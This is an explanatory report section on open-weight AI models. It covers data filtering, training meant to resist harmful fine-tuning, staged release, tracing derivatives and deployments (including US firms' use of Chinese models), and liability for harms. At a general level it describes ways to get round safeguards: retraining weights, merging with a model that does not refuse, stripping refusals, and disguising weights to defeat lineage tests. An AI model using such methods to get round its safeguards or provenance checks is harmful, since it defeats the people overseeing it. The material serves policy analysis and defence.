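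The computing needed for such an attack isn't expensive. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so 300 million tokens would take about 12 billion billion calculations. A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second could finish in under nine hours. The attacker assumed in OpenAI's test could afford far more computing than that. Finding that much relevant text, and understanding it well enough to check the results, is probably harder than getting the computing. Filtering is therefore more of an obstacle to novices than to well-funded experts.

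*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a generally capable model can work with facts in its prompt. This limitation matters more as models get better at finding and combining documents.

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction, and found no substantial effect on biology scores. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A model trained on fifty descriptions of a technique instead of a hundred can still learn it, whereas the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to remove the subject altogether.

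Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good general assistant. But finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which most users want. Even in biology, filtering can hurt legitimate users. If Heron's developer removed everything about dangerous animal viruses, Heron might be worse at recognising foot-and-mouth disease, and the veterinary college would have to supply the missing texts itself.

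### Training a model to resist change

Developers can also try to make the weights themselves harder to alter for harmful purposes. In one approach, the training software repeatedly simulates an attack. It copies the model, trains the copy on harmful material for a number of steps, and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack works less well, while trying to preserve the model's useful abilities:

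quantity to minimise = error on useful tasks − (importance of resistance × error on harmful tasks after the simulated attack)

The minus sign means that the software favours weights that leave the attacked copy still making many errors on harmful tasks. But the software can simulate only some attacks. A real attacker may train for longer, use different data or choose another method, and can keep trying until something works because the model is on their own computer.

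Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at best. He also said choosing training data carefully improves resistance about tenfold. One step may include much more text than another, but a few hundred would usually take minutes or hours on suitable hardware.

Merging is another way around these measures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2024 study of merging and safety whose title ends "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". A person who merges a protected version of Heron with a derivative that doesn't refuse requests may weaken the protection without further training.

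A method that resisted all later training would also stop the Ethiopian clinics from making the changes they need to the weights. Developers want a model that outsiders can adapt to Tigrinya but not to weapons, even though both adaptations use the same training rule. They therefore have to block only particular changes, which is harder than blocking all of them. This is a technical version of Zittrain's search for narrow measures, and so far it has delayed misuse more than it has prevented it.

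### Releasing in stages

Staged release means increasing access gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with an early language model, GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November. A developer can also begin with a hosted version, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. NTIA says this allows time for safety research and for risks at one stage to appear before the next begins.

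This approach is useful because it postpones an irreversible decision. While Heron is hosted, its developer can watch for trouble and cancel the next stage. The delay also helps defenders prepare. But useful research can take months or years, according to work that NTIA cites. A developer whose rivals are about to release something similar may not want to wait that long.

Sharing weights with selected researchers risks a leak. Meta tried to limit access to LLaMA this way, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Hosting the model first avoids this risk, but it may not reveal what people could do by retraining the model. Developers still need a test like OpenAI's, ideally with outside experts, before they publish the weights.

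### Predicting the first major attack

Much of this argument concerns attacks that haven't happened. In October 2026, a group of researchers tried to make the debate easier to test by publishing nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack in which AI assists with cyber, biological or chemical weapons (Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, 2026). In an interview (Pazzanese, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026), Casper, one of the researchers, defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

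Casper expected that the cause would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction. But "poor safeguards" needs a definition in advance, because almost any safeguards that failed will look poor after an attack. An attack using a poorly protected closed model would also fit the prediction, but it would be little evidence about the danger of releasing weights.

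Other researchers doubt that terrorists will use AI in such dramatic ways. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, from the CTC at West Point, argues that many predicted threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

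Terrorists have historically preferred simple tools, which is good evidence against expecting them to attempt difficult laboratory work just because a model can describe it. That preference is less reassuring about whether they will use the models themselves, since accessibility and adaptability are two of Zittrain's criteria for a generative technology, and volunteers have made open-weight models cheaper and easier to run. To judge whether a model played an important part in an attack, investigators would need to know which version the attackers used, what help it gave them, and whether they could have got the same help elsewhere.

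## What can still be traced after release?

After developers release a model's weights, they or others may want to trace copies of the file, derivatives, deployments (the products and services that run the model) and harms the model contributed to. Most of the evidence is on other people's computers, and evidence about one of the four often reveals little about the rest. A website's records might show that a hospital downloaded Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, but not whether any doctor used it.

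| What someone wants to trace | Who holds the evidence | What usually stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Websites that host the file, and people who keep it | Copies that people pass on privately |
| Derivatives | Whoever altered the model, and anyone who can examine its weights or outputs | Unpublished derivatives, and published ones whose makers don't name the parent |
| Deployments | The firm that runs the model and, in part, its cloud provider | Which model is inside a product, and how heavily the firm uses it |
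| Harms | Victims, investigators and the attacker | Which model the attacker used, if any |

### Copies

Exact copies are the easiest to recognise. A program can reduce any file to a short code called a hash. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one of Heron's 8 billion weights produces a different one. Hugging Face could therefore find every exact copy of Heron on its own site, even if uploaders had renamed it. It couldn't find compressed copies this way, because compression rounds the weights and so changes the file, and it can't search for copies on people's own computers.

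A website can also record how often people download a file from it. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, said that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) on the news blog Bot Mutiny. Their share of use may differ from their share of downloads, since one download can supply a whole company.

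### What people declare about derivatives

Most of what outsiders know about derivative models comes from the people who made them. On Hugging Face, developers describe their models in model cards and optional labels. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to build their family trees of models.

People often leave these labels blank. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method (such as fine-tuning or compression) were empty. Ordinary software has better records because programmers usually install components through a package manager, a tool that reads a list of components and their versions. Hugging Face relies on uploaders to fill in the equivalent details by hand.

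Suppose Heron's developer discovers that Heron confuses the doses of two drugs and publishes a warning. If the hobbyist who compressed Heron-Vet never mentioned Heron, the developer of the farmers' app may read the warning without realising that it applies to the app.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that even popular models are poorly documented. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence. But only 376 had fields specifically about safety, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do.

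More popular models did not have better documentation. Downloads explained less than one per cent of the variation in how many governance terms a model card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. But counting terms is a crude measure, because a card can include a safety term without giving useful information about the danger.

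Chae and colleagues found that many cards do this. A card may warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how the developer tested it or what made its safeguards fail. Cards also rarely give a standard account of how other models influenced the one they describe. If Heron's developer trained it partly on answers from another company's model, Heron could pick up that model's behavior, including which topics it refuses to discuss. Heron would then be partly derived from that model without copying any of its weights, and the veterinary college couldn't learn this from an ordinary card.

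Their larger argument is that a model card can inform people but can't set rules or assign responsibility. They propose a remedy with three parts:

- **Safety cards.** A standard card would record which models influenced this one, where its safety behaviour came from, and how it performed in specific safety tests.
- **Acceptable use policies.** Developers would work from a common template instead of each inventing their own rules.
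- **Licences.** Developers would use licences written for open-weight models that include the use policy. Ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT grant such broad rights that they leave little room for restrictions.

Qwen shows why a model's card and licence should refer to its usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but none of the model cards or licences that Chae and colleagues examined mention it, so someone could read them all without learning that the policy exists.

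The safety card would be most useful to people who already want to document their work. The veterinary college would probably fill it in gladly. Someone hiding where a model came from could leave it blank or lie, unless the website checked the answers. The card for a fifth-generation derivative would also depend on four earlier people having kept good records.

### Reconstructing missing records

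Ajibode and colleagues tried to fill the gaps automatically. Their method, Semantic Fingerprinting, uses a language model's configuration file, which describes the model's structure, such as its number of layers, so that software can build an empty network before loading the weights. Even careless uploaders normally include this file because Hugging Face's standard software can't load a model without it.

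The method looks at which settings appear in the file, ignoring their values, and combines this with the labels on the model's page. The researchers trained classifiers on models with complete records, then used the classifiers to predict what was missing from other models' records. This can work because derivatives often lose general settings, such as "temperature", which controls how varied a model's answers are, and gain specialised ones, such as details of how the weights were compressed.

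The classifiers identified a model's type with 97.7 per cent accuracy and its task with 91.3 per cent. They outperformed older methods that infer a model's details from those of related models. They could also make predictions for isolated models, for which the older methods sometimes produced no prediction.

The researchers then predicted missing licences and reuse methods for 167,089 models, which raised the number of traceable chains of model reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning was much more common than the original records suggested. The share of licence patterns with a conflict, such as a non-commercial model leading to a commercial one, rose only from 34.8 to 36.8 per cent, so the poor records had left out many conflicts but only slightly understated how common they were.

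These are mostly reconstructions of how one model came from another. The data already linked parents to children, so the new chains don't show that the method can find a concealed parent. A predicted licence is only a guess about the missing label and gives nobody permission to use the model. Someone who wanted to mislead the classifiers could probably edit the settings and labels, so the method is better suited to filling in information that uploaders forgot than to detecting deception.

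### Comparing weights

To find a concealed parent, investigators have to examine the models themselves. The simplest test is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. If the veterinary college fine-tuned Heron lightly, nearly all the differences will be small. Two models trained separately normally start from different random numbers, so their corresponding weights are largely unrelated.

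Heavy retraining makes this comparison less reliable, as does pruning, which removes the less important weights. A person can also disguise a model by reordering the units within a layer and rearranging the next layer to fit. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer match the original's when compared position by position.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate test in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. They use the weights of the suspected parent and child to construct a third model, which represents what changed between them:

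change weight = parent's initial weight + parent's final weight − child's weight

Suppose one of Heron's weights was 0.02 before training and 0.25 at release, and the corresponding weight in Heron-Vet is 0.30. The change model's weight is then 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.30, or −0.03. After repeating this for every weight, the researchers give all three models the same test inputs and convert each model's responses into a list of numbers. If Heron-Vet came from Heron, its list and the change model's list should add up to approximately Heron's list. A closer match gives a higher score, and a score above a set threshold counts as evidence of descent.

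The test is meant for disputes in which a developer suspects that somebody has stolen a model and released an altered version, or in which somebody falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. Shang and colleagues assumed that a thief might know about the test and try to defeat it by pruning the model or fine-tuning it repeatedly. They report that the test remained reliable against such evasion for language models, image generators and classifiers.

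Those results depend on considerable cooperation. A trusted authority needs the weights of both models, the random initial weights from which the parent was trained, and suitable test inputs. Heron's developer might not have kept the initial weights. The suspected child's weights are easy to get if someone has published them, but the parent's owner might need a court's help to examine a model that a company runs privately.

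The mathematical argument implies that a true child should pass the test, but it doesn't rule out an unrelated model passing too. Confidence in a positive result therefore has to come from experiments showing that unrelated models usually score below the threshold.

Developers could instead hide an identifying mark in the weights before release. Shang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and pruning can damage such marks. This method also doesn't help trace models that have already been released without a mark.

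### Comparing outputs

If the weights are secret, an investigator can compare the models' answers. But even unrelated models will agree on some answers. Almost any language model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so the investigator needs to know whether the two models agree more than unrelated models would.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sets out a way to do this. The investigator starts with a pool of possible parents, most of them presumably unrelated to the model in question, and then follows these steps:

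1. Give every model the same unfinished sentences and record how each continues them. The researchers used 100,000 sentences.
2. Measure how far each candidate's answers are from those of the model under investigation, and find the closest candidate.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates many times, to see how often chance alone would make one of them look so close.
4. If this happens in no more than 5 per cent of the shuffles, add the closest candidate to the list of likely ancestors and remove it from the pool.
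5. Repeat with the remaining candidates until none stands out.

Suppose Heron-Vet gives the same next word as Heron for 80 per cent of the sentences, but matches each of four other models for only about 53 per cent. Heron stands out, so the procedure adds it to the list. The other four match Heron-Vet about equally often, so the procedure stops. If Heron-Vet had been a merge of two models, both could have ended up on the list, whereas many older methods look for a single parent.

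Qiu and colleagues tested the procedure on groups drawn from 455 models on Hugging Face. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the procedure's list included both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. On another set of models, which included cases with no parent to find, one version of the procedure was right more than 95 per cent of the time and another more than 97 per cent.

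Older methods did worse as the pool grew because they compared the model with each candidate separately. Every extra comparison is another chance to make a mistake. If each unrelated candidate has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a parent, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 50 candidates is:

1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39, or 39 per cent

Considering the whole pool together reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Step 3 tests whether the candidates are equally distant from the model under investigation, and unrelated models may not be. A model that learned from similar text, or that belongs to the same family without being an ancestor, can look suspiciously close. The researchers found that larger pools made direct parents somewhat harder to identify, partly because they contained more such models.

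Their models also had no more than 3 billion weights, compared with 8 billion for Heron and 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max. They left out models without a recorded parent because they needed known answers to check the results against. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method works equally well on larger models or on ones whose makers are hiding the parent. The method also can't identify a parent that isn't in the pool.

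An output test is harder to run on a finished app than on the model by itself. The farmers' app has standing instructions and a filter, both of which could change its answers. Its developer might also block an account that sent 100,000 unfinished sentences.

### Searching a whole website

Even an accurate test can mislead when its target is rare, as with 10a Labs' sorting of applications. Suppose, using invented figures, that a website has 2 million models, of which 10,000 are derivatives of Heron. A test correctly identifies 95 per cent of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other models.

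| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Derivatives of Heron | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Other models | 19,900 | 1,970,100 | 1,990,000 |
| All models | 29,400 | 1,970,600 | 2,000,000 |

Only about a third of the flags (9,500 of 29,400) are correct. If the website deleted everything the test flagged, it would remove more than two unrelated models for every derivative of Heron. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would leave 1,990 incorrect flags, and about 83 per cent of all flags would then be correct.

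The same problem affects how to read the published results. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 100 cases in which the pool contained a parent and 100 in which it didn't. They reported precision and recall above 0.97, meaning that more than 97 per cent of the flags were right and the method caught more than 97 per cent of the true cases. With equal numbers of each kind of case, precision and recall of exactly 97 per cent would mean a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, a search of the invented website would wrongly flag 59,700 models, and only about 14 per cent of its flags would be right.

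A second test can help if it makes different errors from the first. For example, an output test could narrow 2 million models to 29,400, and comparing weights could then eliminate most of the false matches. The gain would be smaller if both tests produced the same false matches.

These methods are better suited to a particular dispute than to policing a whole website. If the college already suspects that a rival has copied Heron-Vet, a match is much more convincing than one from a blind search, because the investigator has another reason to believe the match.

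### Deployments

A provider of a hosted model knows which accounts use it and how much, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't, because a company can download the file once and run it for years without contacting the developer again. The company knows which model it is running, and its cloud provider may know something about it, but customers usually see only the name of the finished product.

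The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China investigated this problem in 2026. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April, and to the food delivery company DoorDash in July. They reported that they obtained documents and briefings from the three companies, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and received classified briefings. All three companies cooperated, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

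The committees found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared the models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Engineers can find and remove a radio on a mobile phone mast, but people can rename a model, alter it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

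#### Three companies

Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powered an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarised roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. These figures do not measure what share of Airbnb's AI use depends on Qwen. The company said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones.

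IANS reports that DoorDash's engineers had tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted 25 families of Chinese models that it had approved and put to more than trivial use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing for each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

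The number 25 depends heavily on how DoorDash counted. A family can include several models, and one model can serve several products. A $5,000 threshold could also leave out a good deal of use. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, DoorDash could run a model continuously on a rented graphics processor for more than three months before crossing the threshold.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the House report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, this became public "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". Customers who chose Composer 2 before then had no obvious way to know which model it was built on.

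#### Why spending reveals so little

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese model developer. Chinese developers' total sales to American companies would therefore include nothing from either company, despite Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day. Both companies do pay for computing, but that money goes to their server providers, whose bills may not list the model used.

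Other records show part of how these models are used. According to AsiaOne, the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers, were Chinese. OpenRouter can count the tokens that pass through its own service, but not those that Airbnb or DoorDash process elsewhere.

Government contracts can reveal deployments that outsiders couldn't observe. IANS reports that the committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required bidders to integrate DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network not connected to the Internet. A tender shows what a buyer asked for, but it doesn't prove that a working system followed.

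#### Finding out what is running

In the report, the committees also gave four reasons for worrying about the spread of these models. They said that American developers had no competitive alternative at the same price, that Chinese developers had copied abilities from American models, that the Chinese government was using open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks were growing. The copying allegation is partly about lineage. It concerns distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which can leave no shared weights for investigators to compare.

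One group of the report's twelve recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", addresses tracing. As Smalley (2026) describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work.

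A bill of materials would have helped Cursor's customers, because Anysphere knew which model it had started from. It would help less if a company bought a derivative from someone who had kept no records. Ajibode and colleagues similarly argue that such lists will remain largely theoretical until people can reliably recover missing metadata. They suggest that websites could fill in some of the details automatically when people upload models.

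In November 2026, Reuters reported in the article carried by AsiaOne that Trump administration officials were discussing a simpler measure, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage such use without banning it, and it was unclear how much support the idea had.

Customers could learn a model's origin from a bare disclosure, but not how the model behaves now. Thomson Reuters also uses Qwen, but told reporters at Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" the model and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. A company that used Qwen unchanged might have to post the same notice. Customers would learn more if the notice also listed the company's changes and described how it had tested the modified model.

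#### The committees' aims and their critics

The House Select Committee on China explains in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) that the committees investigated the models' origins, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, how companies acquire the models, and whether American policy gave businesses a good alternative. They were not trying to measure the use of open-weight models in general. When they published the report, the two Republican chairmen urged President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

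Chinese commentators had objected before the report appeared. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an August article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the investigation politically driven. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said American politicians were using national security as a pretext, partly to protect leading American AI companies. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, called the inquiry interference in normal business decisions and warned that it could raise costs. China's commerce ministry also rejected the American threats of sanctions over distillation, saying they had no factual or legal basis.

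The companies supplied most of the figures about their use of Chinese models, so doubts about the committees' motives do little to undermine those figures. The motives matter more to what the committees chose to examine, since a company can download an American model such as gpt-oss just as quietly, and its use would be just as hard to track. The committees also described their three cases as illustrations, so the cases are no basis for estimating how many American companies run Chinese models. Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

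### Harms

Reports of harm seldom identify the model, largely because victims and investigators see only its output. The text of a fraudulent e-mail, for example, usually doesn't show which model wrote it, or whether a person did. Many models could have produced nearly the same message.

The provider of a hosted model may have a record of the request and the account that sent it, but with a downloaded model, any such record is probably on the attacker's own computer. Police would have to find the attacker and seize the computer, and even then the model file might be renamed or missing. Provenance tests could help identify a recovered model, but they need a model to examine, so they can't do much with a single e-mail.

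People who respond to incidents also have more urgent questions than which model was used. A bank needs to know how an intruder got in and which accounts are at risk, and it can usually fix the weakness without identifying the model. The Internet Watch Foundation can have an illegal image removed without knowing what generated it.

Developers can try to make a model's outputs traceable. Qiu and colleagues describe watermarks that slightly change how software selects each token. For example, the software might favour words from a secret list, so that a long text contains more of them than chance would explain. This can work for a hosted model because the provider runs the software, but someone who downloads the weights can use different software that omits the watermark.

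Reports occasionally name the model an attacker used. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Investigators who know that the model came from DeepSeek would still need to establish whether the attacker had downloaded the weights or was using the company's servers, because DeepSeek also offers hosted models. Until they know that, the breaches are evidence that attackers use AI, but not that releasing open weights added to the danger.

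The cases where the model is known may also be unrepresentative, because attackers careless enough to reveal their tools may differ from the rest. Counting these cases would probably miss many attacks that used open-weight models. It could also exaggerate the importance of the best-known models, because investigators are more likely to recognise them.

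## Who can be held responsible for what a modified model does?

A court can punish someone for publishing a fake intimate image without knowing which model made it. The law can therefore deal with many harms that tracing tools can't connect to a model, as long as someone identifies the person responsible. It is harder to say what the people who built, altered or distributed the model owe the victim. Zittrain's 2006 article proposes that wrongdoers should answer directly for what they do, and that a technology's maker should carry more liability the more it controls what people can do with the product. Both ideas suit open-weight models reasonably well in ordinary cases. They work badly when the user is anonymous or can't pay for the damage, and they need amending for developers who could have prevented a harm before releasing the weights.

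### Zittrain's two proposals

Zittrain expected that as online harm grew, people would press intermediaries such as Internet service providers to police their customers. Making wrongdoers easier to pursue would relieve some of that pressure. One of his examples was spam, where service providers and makers of e-mail programs were working on ways for a domain to prove that it had sent a message. Providers could then shun any other provider that let its customers send floods of anonymous mail, and recipients would depend less on crude filters that also block legitimate messages.

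Zittrain reasoned similarly about individuals. He disliked the copyright law behind the music industry's lawsuits against file sharers, but observed that the lawsuits did little damage to the PC or the network. He wanted it to be easier to identify Internet users, with legal safeguards so that this happened only for good cause. If someone leaves a home wireless connection open to the neighbours and a stranger uses it to send viruses, the owner may get the blame. After enough such cases, manufacturers will sell routers that are closed by default. If investigators can identify the stranger, the owner can go on sharing.

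Zittrain bases his proposal about makers on a comparison between a TiVo and a PC. If a new TiVo fails to record anything, the company repairs or replaces it under warranty. If a new PC crashes after a week, the manufacturer usually blames software the owner has installed. Zittrain thought PC and operating-system makers were right to accept little responsibility, because it was rarely clear whose product was at fault. But he proposed that if an operating-system maker began deciding which programs could run, it should be responsible for problems as TiVo is. Companies could still sell closed products, but they would have a legal reason to prefer open ones.

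The TiVo and the PC both failed the people who bought them. A stranger is in a different position when someone else uses the product to harm them. But Zittrain invited readers to extend his idea to such cases by comparing the idea to secondary liability, the legal rules that sometimes hold one party responsible for another's wrongdoing.

### Developer, modifier, deployer and user

Two invented incidents show how the proposals might apply to Heron. In one, the farmers' app recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a farmer loses forty cows. In the other, a hobbyist removes Heron's refusals and publishes the modified model, which a stranger uses to write fraudulent e-mails. The table applies Zittrain's reasoning to both incidents and doesn't describe current law.

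| Who | What they control | Responsibility for the wrong dose | Responsibility for the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Training data, trained refusals and the decision to release | Little, unless it knew of the error or promised reliable veterinary advice | Little, unless it ignored an obvious danger before release |
| Modifier (the college or the hobbyist) | Further training, testing and the description of the new model | Substantial for the college, which offered Heron-Vet as a veterinary model | Some for the hobbyist, especially if the model's page advertised it for fraud |
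| Deployer (the app's developer) | Instructions, filters and the choice of version | Most, because it offered the product to farmers and could have blocked advice on doses | None, unless someone runs the altered model as a service for fraudsters |
| User | The request, and what happens to the answer | Some, if the app told the farmer to check with a vet | Most |

A company that hosts its own model is both its developer and its deployer. It would bear more responsibility than Heron's developer for the same output, because it kept control of the model.

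The wrong dose could have come from Heron's original data, the college's case notes, the rounding in the compressed copy or the app's own instructions. Each contributor could blame the others, much as PC makers blamed the owner's other software. Investigators may find the cause more easily than they would with a crashed PC, because they can put the same question to each version of the model. If Heron-Vet gives the right dose at full precision and the wrong one after compression, the rounding is the likely cause. The app's developer could have run the same test, which is a good reason to hold the developer mostly responsible.

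### If nobody can find the user

Direct liability depends on finding the wrongdoer, and hosted providers can help with that. Masnick (2026) notes on the technology blog Techdirt that several people have been arrested for making child abuse images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and that some of the arrests resulted from reports by Musk's social network X. Police lose that source of leads when someone runs a model at home.

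Hosting doesn't guarantee useful leads either. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes the allegations of a plaintiff in Wyoming, whose stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one childhood photograph. According to the complaint, SpaceXAI sent a single report to the national clearinghouse for such cases, included none of the images, and didn't supply the man's network address even after officials asked several times. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

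Offenders also leave traces when they contact victims, publish images or collect money. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, writes that local police learned of James Strahler, an Ohio man, after a woman reported that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Prosecutors could convict him without establishing which platform or model had made each image. But Strahler was harassing former partners, who are much easier to connect to an offender than strangers are.

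Zittrain wanted technology to make users easier to identify, but this is more intrusive for a model that runs offline than for e-mail. E-mail crosses a network, where other companies can check where it came from. To identify someone as they generate an image at home, a developer would need software on that person's computer that reports back, which would make the open-weight model almost a tethered appliance. Identifying people when they publish or send the image is closer to his original idea.

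Some private uses may not be punishable. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court panel found that the US Constitution protects possessing AI-generated child abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

### If the user can't pay

Finding the user may not help the victims much. Suppose someone with $40,000 in savings uses an altered model to attack a group of hospitals and causes $20 million in damage. Even if the hospitals win all of it, they recover 0.2 per cent of their losses. If such attackers have a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, they pay an average of $4,000 per attack, which gives them little financial reason to stop.

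Prison can deter people who have no money, but it doesn't compensate anyone. Neither prison nor a lawsuit is likely to deter a terrorist who expects to die. In 2006 Zittrain was mainly concerned with spam, viruses, invasions of privacy and copyright infringement, and his discussion of direct liability doesn't address a single user who causes a disaster.

In an April 2026 interview, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, Zittrain answered a question about Anthropic's Mythos model and the software flaws it could exploit. He pointed out that people who write software don't bear the full cost of securing it, and that governments normally step in to correct market failures of this kind.

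Making companies with more money pay could correct the failure, but it would also bring back the pressure on gatekeepers that direct liability was supposed to relieve, because a developer who has to pay for users' crimes will want to control its users. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would spread the cost. But insurers would struggle to price cover for a model whose developer can't see how people use it, and the veterinary college or the hobbyist might not be able to afford the premium. For the largest harms, liability after the event is a poor substitute for testing a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

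### If a developer gives up control

If liability falls as control falls, a developer might escape its duties by publishing the weights and announcing that it no longer controls them. Zittrain partly intended this, because he wanted to reward openness. But he also wrote that the configurations makers choose should "inform their duties and liabilities", and publishing weights is one such choice.

A lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raises this problem. Three teenagers in Tennessee had sued SpaceXAI, alleging that someone had used its technology to turn their photographs into child abuse images. In July 2026 they added Stability AI to the case. According to Michigan Public, they allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image models. Their claims include negligence and defective product design, and they want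 better safeguards as well as money.

Their case against Stability AI mostly concerns what it did before release. The company allegedly released Stable Diffusion 1.0 as an open-weight model despite knowing that its training data included child abuse material, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, says that a later version had stronger restrictions but was less popular, and that the company removed the restrictions from its next release. If the plaintiffs can prove this, the company knew how to reduce the danger and decided not to. Stability AI told the reporters that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has implemented robust safeguards.

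The company said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained of censorship. Researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere later found that this version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a newer version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The allegation about what the company knew in 2022 needs other evidence, because the investigation Nobel and colleagues cite, which found thousands of abuse images in a widely used open training dataset, dates from 2023, after Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out. Even if the developer was careless, a court would have to decide how much responsibility remains with the app's maker and the person who used it.

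The case suggests distinguishing a developer's control before release from its control afterwards. Heron's developer can't patch a stranger's copy, but it chose the training data and decided how to test the model. A court could ask whether it removed known abuse images from the data, or tested what the model would do without its refusals. A developer who took such precautions would have a good defence against liability for a stranger's crime. Losing control of the model after release wouldn't excuse a developer for skipping them.

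Duties that continue after release are much harder for open developers to meet. Nobel and colleagues discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to certify safety measures, including monitoring and other obligations after release. In practice, this would have ruled out releasing the weights of those models.

Duties that apply before release have problems too. After a disaster, it is easy to name a test that somebody should have run, but developers can't be sure beforehand which tests a court would expect. A small developer might decide not to publish a harmless model because it can't afford to find out. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by specifying the tests in advance for the most capable models and requiring less for all others.

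### Does a model's output come from a third party?

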